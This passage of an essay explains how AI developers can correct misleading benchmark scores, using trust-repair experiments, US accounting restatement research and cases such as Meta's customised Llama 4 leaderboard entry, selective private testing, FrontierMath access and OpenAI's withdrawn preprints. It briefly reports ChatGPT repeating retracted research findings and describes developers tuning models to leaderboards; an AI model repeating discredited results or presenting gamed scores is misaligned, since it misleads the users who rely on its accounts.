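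A developer should tell the truth even when it expects to get away with lying. Fuoli and colleagues stress that their results are not advice and that companies should never lie to the people who depend on them. Customers who believe a lie about a benchmark choose a product based on false information, and they may build other products on top of that one.

Some guilty developers will be tempted to apologise for a deliberate act as if it had been a mistake. This could restore more trust than an honest confession or a flat denial, since apologising for a mistake produced some of the highest ratings in the job interview experiment. None of the experiments described here tested a false apology of this kind. It would also be a new lie, and the company's messages would expose it if they became public.

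An innocent developer should deny the accusation. When the board cleared the accountant of acting on purpose, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied the accusation and 3.39 if she had apologised. A false apology also misleads people, even though it may look humble. The developer should publish evidence with its denial, because a guilty developer could also claim to be innocent.

### A weak and a strong admission

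The developer in the earlier example ran a benchmark ten times and announced only its best score, 90%. Suppose the ten runs averaged 74%, an engineer had warned the launch manager that the 90% figure would mislead people, and outsiders have now rerun the test and got about 70%. The company could publish either of these statements.

| Subject | Weak admission | Strong admission |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "There has been some confusion about our benchmark results." | "On 3 March we announced that our model solved 90% of the problems. That was misleading." |
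| The facts | "Our model did achieve the score we reported." | "We ran the test ten times. The scores ranged from 62% to 90% and averaged 74%. We published only the highest." |
| Intent | "In hindsight, we could have communicated more clearly." | "An engineer warned the launch manager that the figure would mislead people. The manager published it anyway." |
| What is unknown | "We cannot comment on internal matters." | "We do not yet know whether the chief executive saw the warning. An independent director is investigating and will report by 30 April." |
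| The apology | "We are sorry if anyone was disappointed." | "We are sorry. We misled everyone who chose our model because of that figure." |
| The evidence | "We take transparency very seriously." | "We have published the logs of all ten runs. Anyone may rerun the test and publish the result." |
| The promise | "We will keep improving our processes." | "From today, we will publish the number of runs and the average beside every score." |

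Apologizing for "confusion" implies that readers misunderstood an accurate announcement. A strong apology identifies the misleading figure, so that anyone who has repeated it knows what to correct.

The weak version of the facts is true, since one run did reach 90%, but it repeats the original deception by leaving out the other nine runs. The strong version lets readers see how far the announced result was from the average.

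The weak version hides the company's intent by presenting a deliberate choice as poor communication, which people would probably forgive more easily than deception. If the engineer's warning leaks, they will learn that the company misled them twice. Unlike the apology in the money game, the strong version admits the deception.

Refusing to comment on what is unknown leaves readers to assume the worst, as the students often did. The strong version does not answer the question about the chief executive either, but it states who is trying to answer it and when they will report.

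In the strong apology, the company admits that it did something wrong and says whom it misled. With "if anyone was disappointed," the company admits no wrongdoing. The apology can be short, because an apology alone had so little effect in the money game.

Any company can say it takes transparency seriously. Publishing its logs is stronger evidence, because a company with worse results to hide would be reluctant to do it. Readers should also check whether an admission contains anything they could not have learned elsewhere. A company that confirms only what outsiders have already proved may be admitting as little as it can.

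Readers may give the company's promise little weight at first, since a promise that followed lies had only a small effect in the money game. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that a company's voluntary efforts restore trust by making a repeat seem less likely. A specific promise can help with that because customers can check at the next launch whether the company kept it, which they couldn't do with a promise to "keep improving".

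The strong admission may well reduce trust in the company more than the weak one in the first week, because it confirms that the company deceived people on purpose. None of these experiments tested such a detailed statement or followed a real company for years afterwards, so they cannot show how much of that trust would return. But the strong admission gives customers the information they need to decide whether to believe the next score.

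## What happens to companies that correct their accounts

Unlike most of the experiments on apology and denial, accounting studies can show how long distrust lasts. Researchers have hundreds of cases to study because US law requires companies listed on a stock exchange to publicly correct serious errors in their accounts.

### How a US restatement works

A company that discovers an error in its published accounts must first decide whether the error is material. *Assessing Materiality* (Munter, 2022) explains how the SEC's accounting staff approach this question. Under a Supreme Court test, an error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that knowing about it would have significantly changed a reasonable investor's overall picture.

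If a company reported a profit of $100 million but earned only $70 million, the error would almost certainly be material. The company would have to warn investors to stop relying on the old accounts, and then publish corrected ones. Accountants call this a reissuance, or a "Big R" restatement.

The warning goes on Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular reports. Posner (2004) explained in *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules* that companies have four business days to report most such events. The SEC (2008) does not let them save the warning for their next quarterly or annual report. A company may learn that its revenue figure is wrong months before it works out the right one, and the early warning stops investors from using the false number in the meantime.

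Some errors are too small to matter in any single year but add up. Suppose a company that earns $100 million a year has understated its costs by $2 million a year for five years. None of the five reports is badly wrong, but charging the whole $10 million to the current year could seriously distort that year's profit. The company may then correct the earlier figures when it presents them for comparison in its next regular report, and disclose the error there. This is called a revision, or a "little r" restatement, and it needs no separate warning.

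*AS 2905*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees US auditors, doesn't require a company's auditor to keep checking the accounts after signing its report. But if the auditor later learns of something that might have changed the report, it must find out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed when it signed. If both are true and people are still relying on the accounts, the auditor advises the company to tell them.

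If the company refuses, the auditor notifies every member of the board. Unless a lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor then withdraws the audit report and tells regulators, and any investors known to be using it, to stop relying on it. Even if the company does not cooperate with the auditor's inquiries, the auditor can announce that information has come to light, that the company would not help check it, and that the report is unreliable if the information is true. An executive who wants to hide an error therefore has to hide it from the auditor as well as from investors.

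Companies have more discretion in deciding whether an error is material. According to Munter, quiet revisions rose from about 35% of restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Audit Analytics (2020) counted only 85 reissuances in 2019, a record low. Better controls and audits may explain much of this, since the total number of restatements also fell. But Munter's staff had seen analyses that seemed biased towards finding errors immaterial. The staff were not persuaded by some companies' arguments that investors ignored the figures or that other companies had made the same mistake. Executives have a personal interest in avoiding a reissuance, because it may force them to give back part of their pay.

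The US Government Accountability Office found that about 21% of companies announcing restatements appeared not to have filed the required disclosures (reported in Treasury & Risk, 2006).

### How far share prices fall

*Determinants of market reactions to restatement announcements* (Palmrose, Richardson and Scholz, 2004) covers 403 restatements from 1995 to 1999. Over two days, the companies' shares returned on average about 9 percentage points less than expected. The shortfall was larger when the restatement involved fraud, affected more accounts or reduced reported income.

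A two-day window misses much of the fall in share price. *Do investors see through mistakes in reported earnings?* (Bardos, Golec and Harding, 2011) examined 492 restatements and found that prices began to fall several months before companies announced that they had overstated their earnings. The total fall was about three times as large as the fall at the announcement, and it exceeded what shareholders had gained when the false figures first came out. Even companies that had understated their earnings lost value when they restated.

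When a company's market value falls after it corrects its accounts, part of the fall has nothing to do with lost trust. If accurate accounts would have valued the company at $150 million and false ones raised that to $165 million, its value should drop by $15 million when the truth comes out, even if investors think no worse of the managers. Investors will also subtract the fines and legal settlements they expect the company to pay.

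In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin tried to separate these effects. They collected all 585 cases of financial misrepresentation in which the SEC or the Department of Justice took action between 1978 and 2002. For the 384 companies with enough data, they added up the abnormal returns on the days when news of the case emerged. The average company lost 38% of its value. The table divides the companies' combined loss of $152.5 billion by cause.

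| Cause of the loss | Share of the total | Loss for each $1 of false value |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the false value | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Fines and class action settlements | 8.8% | $0.36 |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $2.71 |

By one estimate, companies lost about 7.5 times as much from damaged reputations as from legal penalties. Customers may buy less from a company they no longer trust, and suppliers and lenders may ask for better terms.

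Karpoff and colleagues, however, measured reputational losses indirectly, by estimating the other losses and attributing the remainder to reputation. That remainder includes any errors in the other estimates, as well as the cost of new controls and of the time managers spend on an investigation, which are not losses of trust. To estimate the false value, the researchers took each company's largest write-off during the case and converted it into market value using a typical ratio for the industry. If false profits had also made a company appear to be growing fast, investors might have paid extra for that growth, and this method would count the loss of that extra value as lost reputation.

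The researchers argue that they probably erred in the other direction, because many of the write-offs had nothing to do with the deception. They also report that large changes to the ratio did not alter their main conclusion. But their figures describe companies that the authorities pursued, so they should not be applied to a company that corrects an innocent mistake.

### What lenders charge

Banks usually set the interest rate on a company loan as a benchmark rate plus a spread. *How Does Financial Misreporting Impact Borrower Reputation?*, by Chava, Huang and Johnson, reports that companies that had deliberately misreported paid spreads 20% to 86% higher in the first eight years after restating their accounts. A company that would otherwise pay a spread of 2 percentage points would pay 2.4 to 3.7 points, which adds $0.4 million to $1.7 million a year to the interest on a $100 million loan.

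The full paper, *The Dynamics of Borrower Reputation Following Financial Misreporting*, compares these companies with similar ones that had not misreported. The difference in spreads lasted at least six years and showed no sign of shrinking, even at companies that took several steps to rebuild their reputations. However, an earlier dissertation, *Two Essays in Corporate Finance*, found that spreads returned to normal within three years at companies that promptly replaced people connected with the misreporting.

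Besides changing the price, lenders made shorter loans after a restatement, attached more conditions and required collateral more often, according to *Corporate Misreporting and Bank Loan Contracting*. A bank that holds collateral has less need to believe the borrower's accounts, so a company's ability to borrow after a restatement is poor evidence that its bank trusts it again.

### Whether investors believe the next report

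A fall in the share price shows that investors think a company is worth less than before. To find out whether investors still believe its accounts, researchers look at how they respond to later earnings reports. Unexpectedly high earnings should raise the price less if investors doubt the figures than if they trust them.

Researchers measure this response with a regression, which fits a straight line through many earnings announcements. Bardos and colleagues give the standard form, which in words is:

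abnormal return = a + b × (unexpected earnings per share ÷ share price) + e

Unexpected earnings are reported earnings minus what investors had expected. The constant *a* is the average abnormal return when earnings match expectations, and *e* covers everything else that moved the price. The slope *b*, called the earnings response coefficient, measures how much the price moves for a given surprise.

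Suppose a share costs $100, investors expect earnings of $5 a share, and the company reports $6. The surprise is $1, or 1% of the share price. If *a* and *e* are zero and the coefficient is 3, the share price rises by 3%, to $103. If the coefficient has fallen to 1.5, the same report raises the price to only $101.50.

The researchers also extended the equation to test whether investors had seen through false earnings before the company corrected them. Suppose the true earnings in the example were $5.40, so that 40 cents of the surprise was real and 60 cents was false. The extended equation gives each part its own coefficient, and the coefficient on the false part would be zero if investors had seen through the error. Among companies that later restated at least one annual report, investors valued the false part as highly as the real part. Investors had traded on wrong numbers for a long time,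 since in the full sample an average of two years passed between the start of the first misstated period and the restatement.

Two studies disagree about how long the coefficient stays low after a restatement. Wilson (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings*, found that it was no longer significantly lower after an average of four quarters. It stayed low longer when companies had misreported revenue or when their share price had dropped sharply at the announcement. Wilson concluded that long-term suspicion of these companies' earnings was unwarranted.

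Chen, Cheng and Lo (2014), in *Is the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements Short-Lived?*, found a much longer fall after what they called material restatements. Unlike the SEC, they used "material" for restatements that met much the same criteria as the irregularities described earlier. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Earnings Restatements Can Cause Long-Term Loss of Credibility* (2014), 343 of the 1,208 restatements in their sample, announced between 1997 and 2006, met this definition.

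After these irregularities, the coefficient fell from about 3.3 to an average of 1.45 and stayed lower for 11 quarters, or nearly three years. After the other restatements, it was lower for only one quarter. The fall was greatest in the first year and smallest in the third, which suggests that investors gradually came to believe the companies again.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. *Is the decline in the information content of earnings following restatements temporary?* (Cheng, Chen and Lo, 2012), an earlier version of their paper, traces the shorter estimate to two choices in previous work. That work combined irregularities with other restatements, and it included only companies with data for both quarters immediately around the announcement, which cut the sample by about half.

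Combining the groups can hide a fall in one of them. Irregularities made up about 28% of the larger sample. If their coefficient fell by 1.85 while the other companies' coefficient had already recovered, the average fall across both groups would be only about 0.5. Researchers could easily miss a fall that small, especially with half the data. A finding that the coefficient was "no longer significantly lower" can therefore mean that the sample was too small to detect the difference, not that investors believed the accounts again.

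The longer estimate probably applies better to deliberate misstatements, and the shorter one to errors. Both studies also found that the fall was shorter or absent at companies that changed their leadership or the oversight of their accounts, although lenders seem to have been harder to persuade.

A lower coefficient could mean that investors have lost trust, or that they think the company's profits have become less stable, so that one good quarter is a weaker guide to the next. Chen and colleagues found that the decline came largely from quarters when the company reported good news, or when its profits depended heavily on accruals, which are amounts it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. Managers have a motive to invent good news, and accruals are easier to manipulate than cash, so this is the pattern one would expect if investors had lost trust.

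Returning to the old coefficient is also a questionable goal. It was about 3.3 in the five quarters before the restatement, when many of the companies were presumably still publishing false figures. Investors responded half as strongly afterwards, and they may have been judging the accounts more accurately.

### Burying the correction

*Stealth Disclosure of Accounting Restatements* (Files, Swanson and Tse, 2009) compared companies that announced a restatement of their accounts in the headline of a press release, companies that mentioned it further down, and companies that just changed the old figures and added a brief footnote.

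| Where the restatement appeared | Return over 3 days | Return over 20 days | Companies sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | −8.3% | −7.9% | 27% |
| Body of the press release | −4.0% | −6.4% | 16% |
| Footnote | −1.5% | −3.2% | 0% |

Putting the news below the headline seems mostly to have delayed the fall in price. After three days, companies that put the news in the headline had lost 4.3 percentage points more than those that put it in the body of the release. After 20 days, the difference was only 1.5 points, small enough to be due to chance. Prices kept falling even at companies with no further news, probably because investors were still working out what the original release meant. Much of this later fall came at companies followed by three or more analysts.

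Companies are more likely to put small errors in footnotes, so the table partly compares serious misstatements with trivial ones. When the researchers controlled for seriousness, the format of the announcement still helped predict the three-day return but not the 20-day return. The legal advantage of a less prominent announcement lasted longer. Moving a restatement down one level roughly halved the odds of a lawsuit.

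Many quiet corrections may be too minor to need a separate announcement. *Do stealth restatements convey material information?* compares restatements that companies disclosed only in their regular reports with those they disclosed on Form 8-K. Those disclosed only in regular reports changed net income less often, and share prices showed no detectable response to them for up to 22 trading days. But companies are the first to judge which errors are trivial, and Chung and Cohen (2019), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, point out that there are no clear guidelines for deciding when an error is serious enough to require a warning to investors.

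A company that puts a correction in a headline when it could have used a footnote accepts a faster fall in its share price and a greater risk of being sued. The headline is therefore better evidence of honesty than the same announcement from a company that had no choice. Investors see little of this difference in the first few days, when the more open company has usually lost more value.

### What the studies leave out

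Researchers can study only the misstatements that someone found. Karpoff and colleagues had no information on how many companies falsified their accounts and escaped notice. The studies therefore compare companies that restated their accounts with companies that did not, some of which may have been hiding errors. An executive deciding whether to confess would want to know how confessing compares with staying silent and perhaps never being caught, but these data don't show that.

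Many companies also failed or left the stock exchange before researchers could see whether anyone trusted them again. In the study of lost reputation, this happened to 190 of the 384 companies while their cases were still open. A study of later earnings reports must leave out companies that stopped publishing them, and a study of loan prices must leave out companies that no bank would lend to, so both probably make recovery look easier than it was.

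A company's share price can also rise while investors distrust its accounts, if they expect higher profits. This may happen when a company admits to inflating its sales on the same day that it wins a huge contract. The earnings response coefficient, which is how strongly the price reacts to unexpected earnings, measures belief in the accounts more directly, but it too covers only investors.

The data are also fairly old, since most of these restatements came before or shortly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on US company accounts. *Financial Reporting Credibility after SOX* (Hirschey, Smith and Wilson, 2010) refers to a more subdued market response to restatements after the act, so the older price falls may be larger than a company would face now.

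### What carries over to AI developers

Company accounts follow common standards, so accountants can usually agree on whether a figure broke the rules. Benchmarks often have no such standards, which is how GPT-6 Astra could get two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 that were both accurate. Companies must also have their accounts audited and correct material errors. The restatement rules do not apply to a benchmark score in a launch post, even if the developer is publicly traded.

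The closest parallel to a launch post is the press release in which a company announces its quarterly profit before filing its formal report. Sometimes the figure changes between the two. *Do Managers Transparently Disclose Earnings Announcement Revisions?* (Hills, Kubic and Sterin, 2025) covers more than 1,350 such changes from 2004 to 2021, 74% of which reduced earnings per share. It found no explicit guidance on how companies should disclose these changes, and SEC staff said they knew of none.

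Companies published a separate correction in 47% of the cases and otherwise only put the new figure in the formal report. They were more likely to announce a change if it was large, reduced their earnings or meant they had missed a target. This is encouraging, since they could have chosen to hide the worst news. But companies that had also announced a profit figure calculated by their own method were less likely to publish a correction, which left investors unsure whether that figure had changed too. AI developers often report results from their own versions of a test, and might leave customers equally unsure.

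Trading around the formal report was heavier when companies had announced the correction, which suggests that many investors overlooked the unannounced ones. Staying silent did not clearly protect managers. Chief executives, finance chiefs and auditors left the silent companies at similar or slightly higher rates than the others, and the SEC later examined the silent companies' Form 8-K filings more closely.

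These companies knew that the correct figure would appear in a formal report within weeks, whether or not they drew attention to it. An AI developer that publishes a wrong score usually doesn't have to publish a second document containing the right one. Without that pressure, developers might openly correct fewer than 47% of their wrong scores, though none of these studies measured how often they do.

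The difference between errors and deliberate misstatements probably applies to AI developers too, because it matches the experiments on trust. A developer that made an honest mistake may face only a short period of doubt, but one that lied should expect people to distrust its good news for much longer. Customers may also be slowest to believe results they cannot check, such as scores on a private test, much as investors were most suspicious of profits that companies had not yet received in cash.

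The size and length of these effects do not carry over to AI developers. A privately owned developer has no daily share price to fall, and customers who depend on its model may stay because they have no good alternative. Trust in a developer also would not necessarily recover after 11 quarters. The companies in that study reported earnings every quarter under common rules, and auditors checked their annual accounts, so investors kept receiving evidence about whether the companies had reformed. A developer that releases models at irregular intervals, changes its benchmarks each time and lets nobody rerun the tests gives customers much less evidence. They might distrust it for longer than investors distrusted those companies, or forget the breach and trust it again without good reason.

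## Correcting a published benchmark result

A misleading benchmark score may go uncorrected until someone outside the company notices it, as happened in April 2025 with Meta's Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick. Its launch post listed a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a website where people type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the score put Maverick in second place.

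Testers then discovered that Meta had entered a version of Maverick "optimized for conversationality" on the leaderboard, which was different from the one they could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had correctly labelled this version "Experimental", and the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models. But readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the free one. When The Verge asked, Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions.

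A more serious accusation appeared at the same time. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quoted an anonymous post alleging that Meta's leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the last stage of training, which would let a model memorise the answers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, responded that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He blamed the uneven results on outside services that had not finished setting up the models.

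On 8 April, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, promised to test the public version and said it was updating its policies.

The comparisons showed that the customised Maverick gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted for style, this version fell from second place to fifth. The public version ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

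Outside testers made mistakes too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score on its index from 36 to 43, and Maverick's from 49 to 50, after it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He added that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organisation".

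People who retell this story often merge accusations that rest on very different evidence.

| Claim | Who made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The leaderboard version was not the public version | Testers, then LMArena | Meta acknowledged it in April 2025 |
| The team used different models for different benchmarks to raise its scores | LeCun | LeCun's interview; Fortune also reports that Meta later admitted it |
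| Leaders suggested training on test sets | An anonymous post | Meta denied it, and LeCun's quoted remarks do not confirm it |
| Zuckerberg sidelined the team | LeCun | LeCun's account |

*Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) also reported the sidelining, but it relied on the same interview and so does not independently confirm it. LeCun was leaving the company and openly criticising its new leadership.

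Al-Dahle's denial may have been true, but it addressed only the accusation about training. Customers who had chosen Maverick for its second-place ranking also needed to know how the downloadable model would have scored, and LMArena provided that figure.

Outsiders cannot tell from the sidelining of a team whether the company's next scores will be sound. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, Fortune (2026) recalled the Llama 4 affair and treated the new results as provisional until independent experts had tested them. Waiting was reasonable after Llama 4, even though the new figures may well have been accurate.

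### The best of 27 tries

Meta had also tested many versions of its models on the leaderboard before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025, and the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta. Meta had 16 more on another leaderboard, for models that read images, bringing its total to 43.

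A developer that tests 27 versions and publishes only the best score will tend to publish a score that is too high. Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good. Their scores will still differ, because only a limited number of people vote on each:

measured score = true score + luck

The luck in a benchmark score averages zero, and the standard error measures its typical size. A single score has about a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard errors above the truth. The chance that at least one of 27 scores does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47%. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be 2.0 standard errors too high.

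Singh and colleagues provide the figures to convert this into leaderboard points. They submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. The lower score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would therefore gain about 22 points by luck. A 22-point lead means winning only about 53% of the votes, but it can be enough to pass several competitors.

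A real developer's versions differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. In their simulation, a developer that tried 20 versions gained about 50 points.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily, and it estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

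The two estimates differ mainly in their assumed spread of scores. The best of 20 scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. The best of 50 is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5. The experiment with identical models suggests a standard deviation of about 11 from luck alone. The simulated versions also differed in true quality, so some of their 50-point gain would be a real improvement in the model.

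LMArena argued that luck affects a score less as more people vote. If a score were a simple average, 22 points of luck in the first 1,000 votes would shrink to about 7 after 2,000 more. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. This helps people who look at the leaderboard a month later more than people who read the launch post, where the developer quotes the score on the first day.

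LMArena also argued that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. But customers benefit only if the developer releases the winning version. LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet the customised Maverick had taken second place without being publicly available. Willison criticised an earlier reply from LMArena for ignoring the hidden scores, which would help people judge how well a developer is doing by showing, for example, whether it reached 1417 on its first attempt or only once in 27 attempts.

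Tuning a model for a leaderboard can raise its score far more than luck can. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without leaderboard data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the leaderboard's site, while the copy trained on 70% leaderboard data won 49.9%. The leaderboard data did not improve the model's score on a general knowledge test. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. But the customised Maverick was tuned for human voters, which probably explains its high rank better than luck does.

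Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The paper's main proposals were that LMArena should permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and set a public limit on how many versions a developer may test, for example three at a time. A developer can publish the number of versions it tried beside its score without waiting for LMArena to agree.

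### FrontierMath

A score can also mislead when readers do not know who had access to the test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and highlighted its result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI had commissioned from mathematicians. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and that both organisations had agreed to keep this secret until the announcement. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train the model on the problems.

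Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. He said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who was funding their work. OpenAI could see much of the problem set, but Epoch was withholding some problems as a safeguard. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said the company had downloaded the problems only after finalising o3's training data.

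Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the score may have accurately recorded what the model did, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But readers would have wanted to know about the arrangement. A company that has seen the questions can raise its score in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and a verbal promise gives them no written terms to hold it to.

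Epoch's admission let readers discount the score if they wished, but someone had to run the test again to find out whether the score was right. Epoch did so when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and measured about 10%, whereas OpenAI had announced more than 25%. Epoch said the gap could have arisen without cheating, because OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or a better harness, and the two tests used different sets of problems. As with Maverick, the published score came from a different system than the one customers received.

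### A correction within a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers because of one wrong sign, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and would withdraw any paper it could not fix.

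A year earlier, after the Erdős affair, most of the misleading posts had disappeared. This time, a mathematician who had started to build on one of the three papers could find out that it was wrong, why, and which other papers failed as a result. OpenAI had identified the results that depended on the error, which a developer also needs to do when it corrects a benchmark score.

The low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the remaining papers are right. Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but nobody can read 722 manuscripts in a day, so that is only a minimum for the error rate. The speed of the withdrawals is better evidence of how the company treats errors once it knows of them. But OpenAI lost little by withdrawing three papers when it had more than 700 left, and a developer whose launch rests on a single score has much more to lose.

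Correcting the errors promptly did not satisfy everyone. On the day of the withdrawals, a campaign group of professional mathematicians called the mass release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, reposted the statement. The group objected to what OpenAI was doing to mathematics, which an accurate list of errors does not address.

### What scientific retractions show

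Scientists have corrected published results for much longer than AI developers have, and researchers have measured the effects. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that after scientists had to retract a paper, their earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year compared with closely matched papers by others. Readers had apparently come to doubt work that nobody had shown to be wrong. There was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

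*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) found that citations to life scientists' earlier work fell by about 10% after they had a paper retracted. Eminent scientists suffered a larger loss than little-known ones if the retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but not if it followed an honest mistake.

The two studies suggest that a developer should report its own errors before anyone else does, and that a famous developer has more to lose from deception than an obscure one. The case for reporting early is weaker than it looks, because scientists who report themselves have usually made honest mistakes, while those who invented their data rarely admit it. Part of the difference that Lu and colleagues found may therefore reflect the kind of error rather than who reported it.

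Self-reporting is still fairly good evidence of honesty, because a dishonest company has little reason to reveal an error that nobody else has found. It does have a reason to reveal one that a journalist is about to publish, and the two announcements look alike when they are made. A developer can help readers tell them apart by stating when it learned of the error, who found it and whether anyone outside the company had already asked about it. If Meta had explained in its launch post that the 1417 score came from a customised model, this would have been a minor detail of the launch instead of a scandal.

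Citations are also a rough measure of trust. A scientist may stop citing an author out of embarrassment, or keep citing a paper without believing it. But citations show which work other experts chose to build on, and most of the laboratory experiments on apology could not measure that.

### A correction procedure

A developer should first withdraw the old figure, even if it does not yet know the right one, as US companies do when they find a serious error in their accounts. It should leave the figure visible but crossed out, with the date and the reason beside it. If the developer deletes the figure, copies will remain in news stories, sales slides and other people's comparison tables, and anyone who checks the original page will find no sign that they are wrong.

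AI systems can also repeat withdrawn results. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to an article archived in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A correction should therefore appear on the same page as the original claim, in plain text, where both people and software will find it.

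Next, the developer should publish every run and the settings for each, including failed runs, runs on earlier versions and runs on private leaderboards. Readers cannot allow for luck unless they know how many attempts there were. If the team had a good reason to discard a run, such as a server crash halfway through, it should still list the run and give the reason.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, offer a usable checklist. They had found two reports whose scores for nominally the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points, and after an afternoon's reading they still could not tell which to cite. They propose that anyone who reports a score should disclose:

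- the exact version of the benchmark, the questions used and the software that graded the answers;
- the harness, including the instructions and tools given to the model and the rule for when it stops;
- the model, its settings, the date of the test and how the testers combined several attempts into one score;
- the cost, in computing, time and money;
- the number of failures of each kind.

The cost matters because one model may reach 90% on the first attempt and another only after a thousand attempts per problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight well-known papers on AI agents from 0 to 1 on how much of this they disclosed. The average was 0.38, and none reported its costs. One person did all the scoring, so the exact figure is uncertain. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also stress that disclosure does not make a result correct. A developer could fill in all five items truthfully and still have trained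 its model on the answers.

The correction must also identify the exact model. A name such as "Maverick" is not enough, because it covered two versions with very different ranks. Developers sometimes redirect a product name to a newer model without telling anyone, which is why Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the test. The company should state whether customers can use the version it tested. If they can't, it should publish a separate score for the version they can use and put that score in the headline.

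An outsider should then rerun the test on the version of the model that customers receive. The company should agree in writing that the outsider may publish any result, and should disclose who is paying, who owns the questions and who has seen them. FrontierMath would have caused much less trouble if readers had known those things in December 2024. It also helps if the outsider runs the test with both its own harness and the developer's, since the two scores can differ by more than the error being corrected.

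Rerunning the same questions won't detect memorised answers, because a model trained on the answers will score just as well the second time. If the original problem may have been contamination, the outsider needs new questions of similar difficulty. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose running AI tests like supervised school exams. The questions would stay secret until the test begins, every model would run in the same sealed environment, and the organisers would later retire some questions and publish them for inspection. They have built only a prototype, and they acknowledge that secret tests require outsiders to trust whoever keeps the questions.

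Finally, the company should notify the people who relied on the old figure. It can write to business customers who signed up after the announcement, leaderboard operators who display the score, and journalists and researchers who quoted it. The message should list the other claims that no longer hold, because most readers will not try to work out whether the change matters from a statement like "We have updated our benchmark results."

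### A worked example

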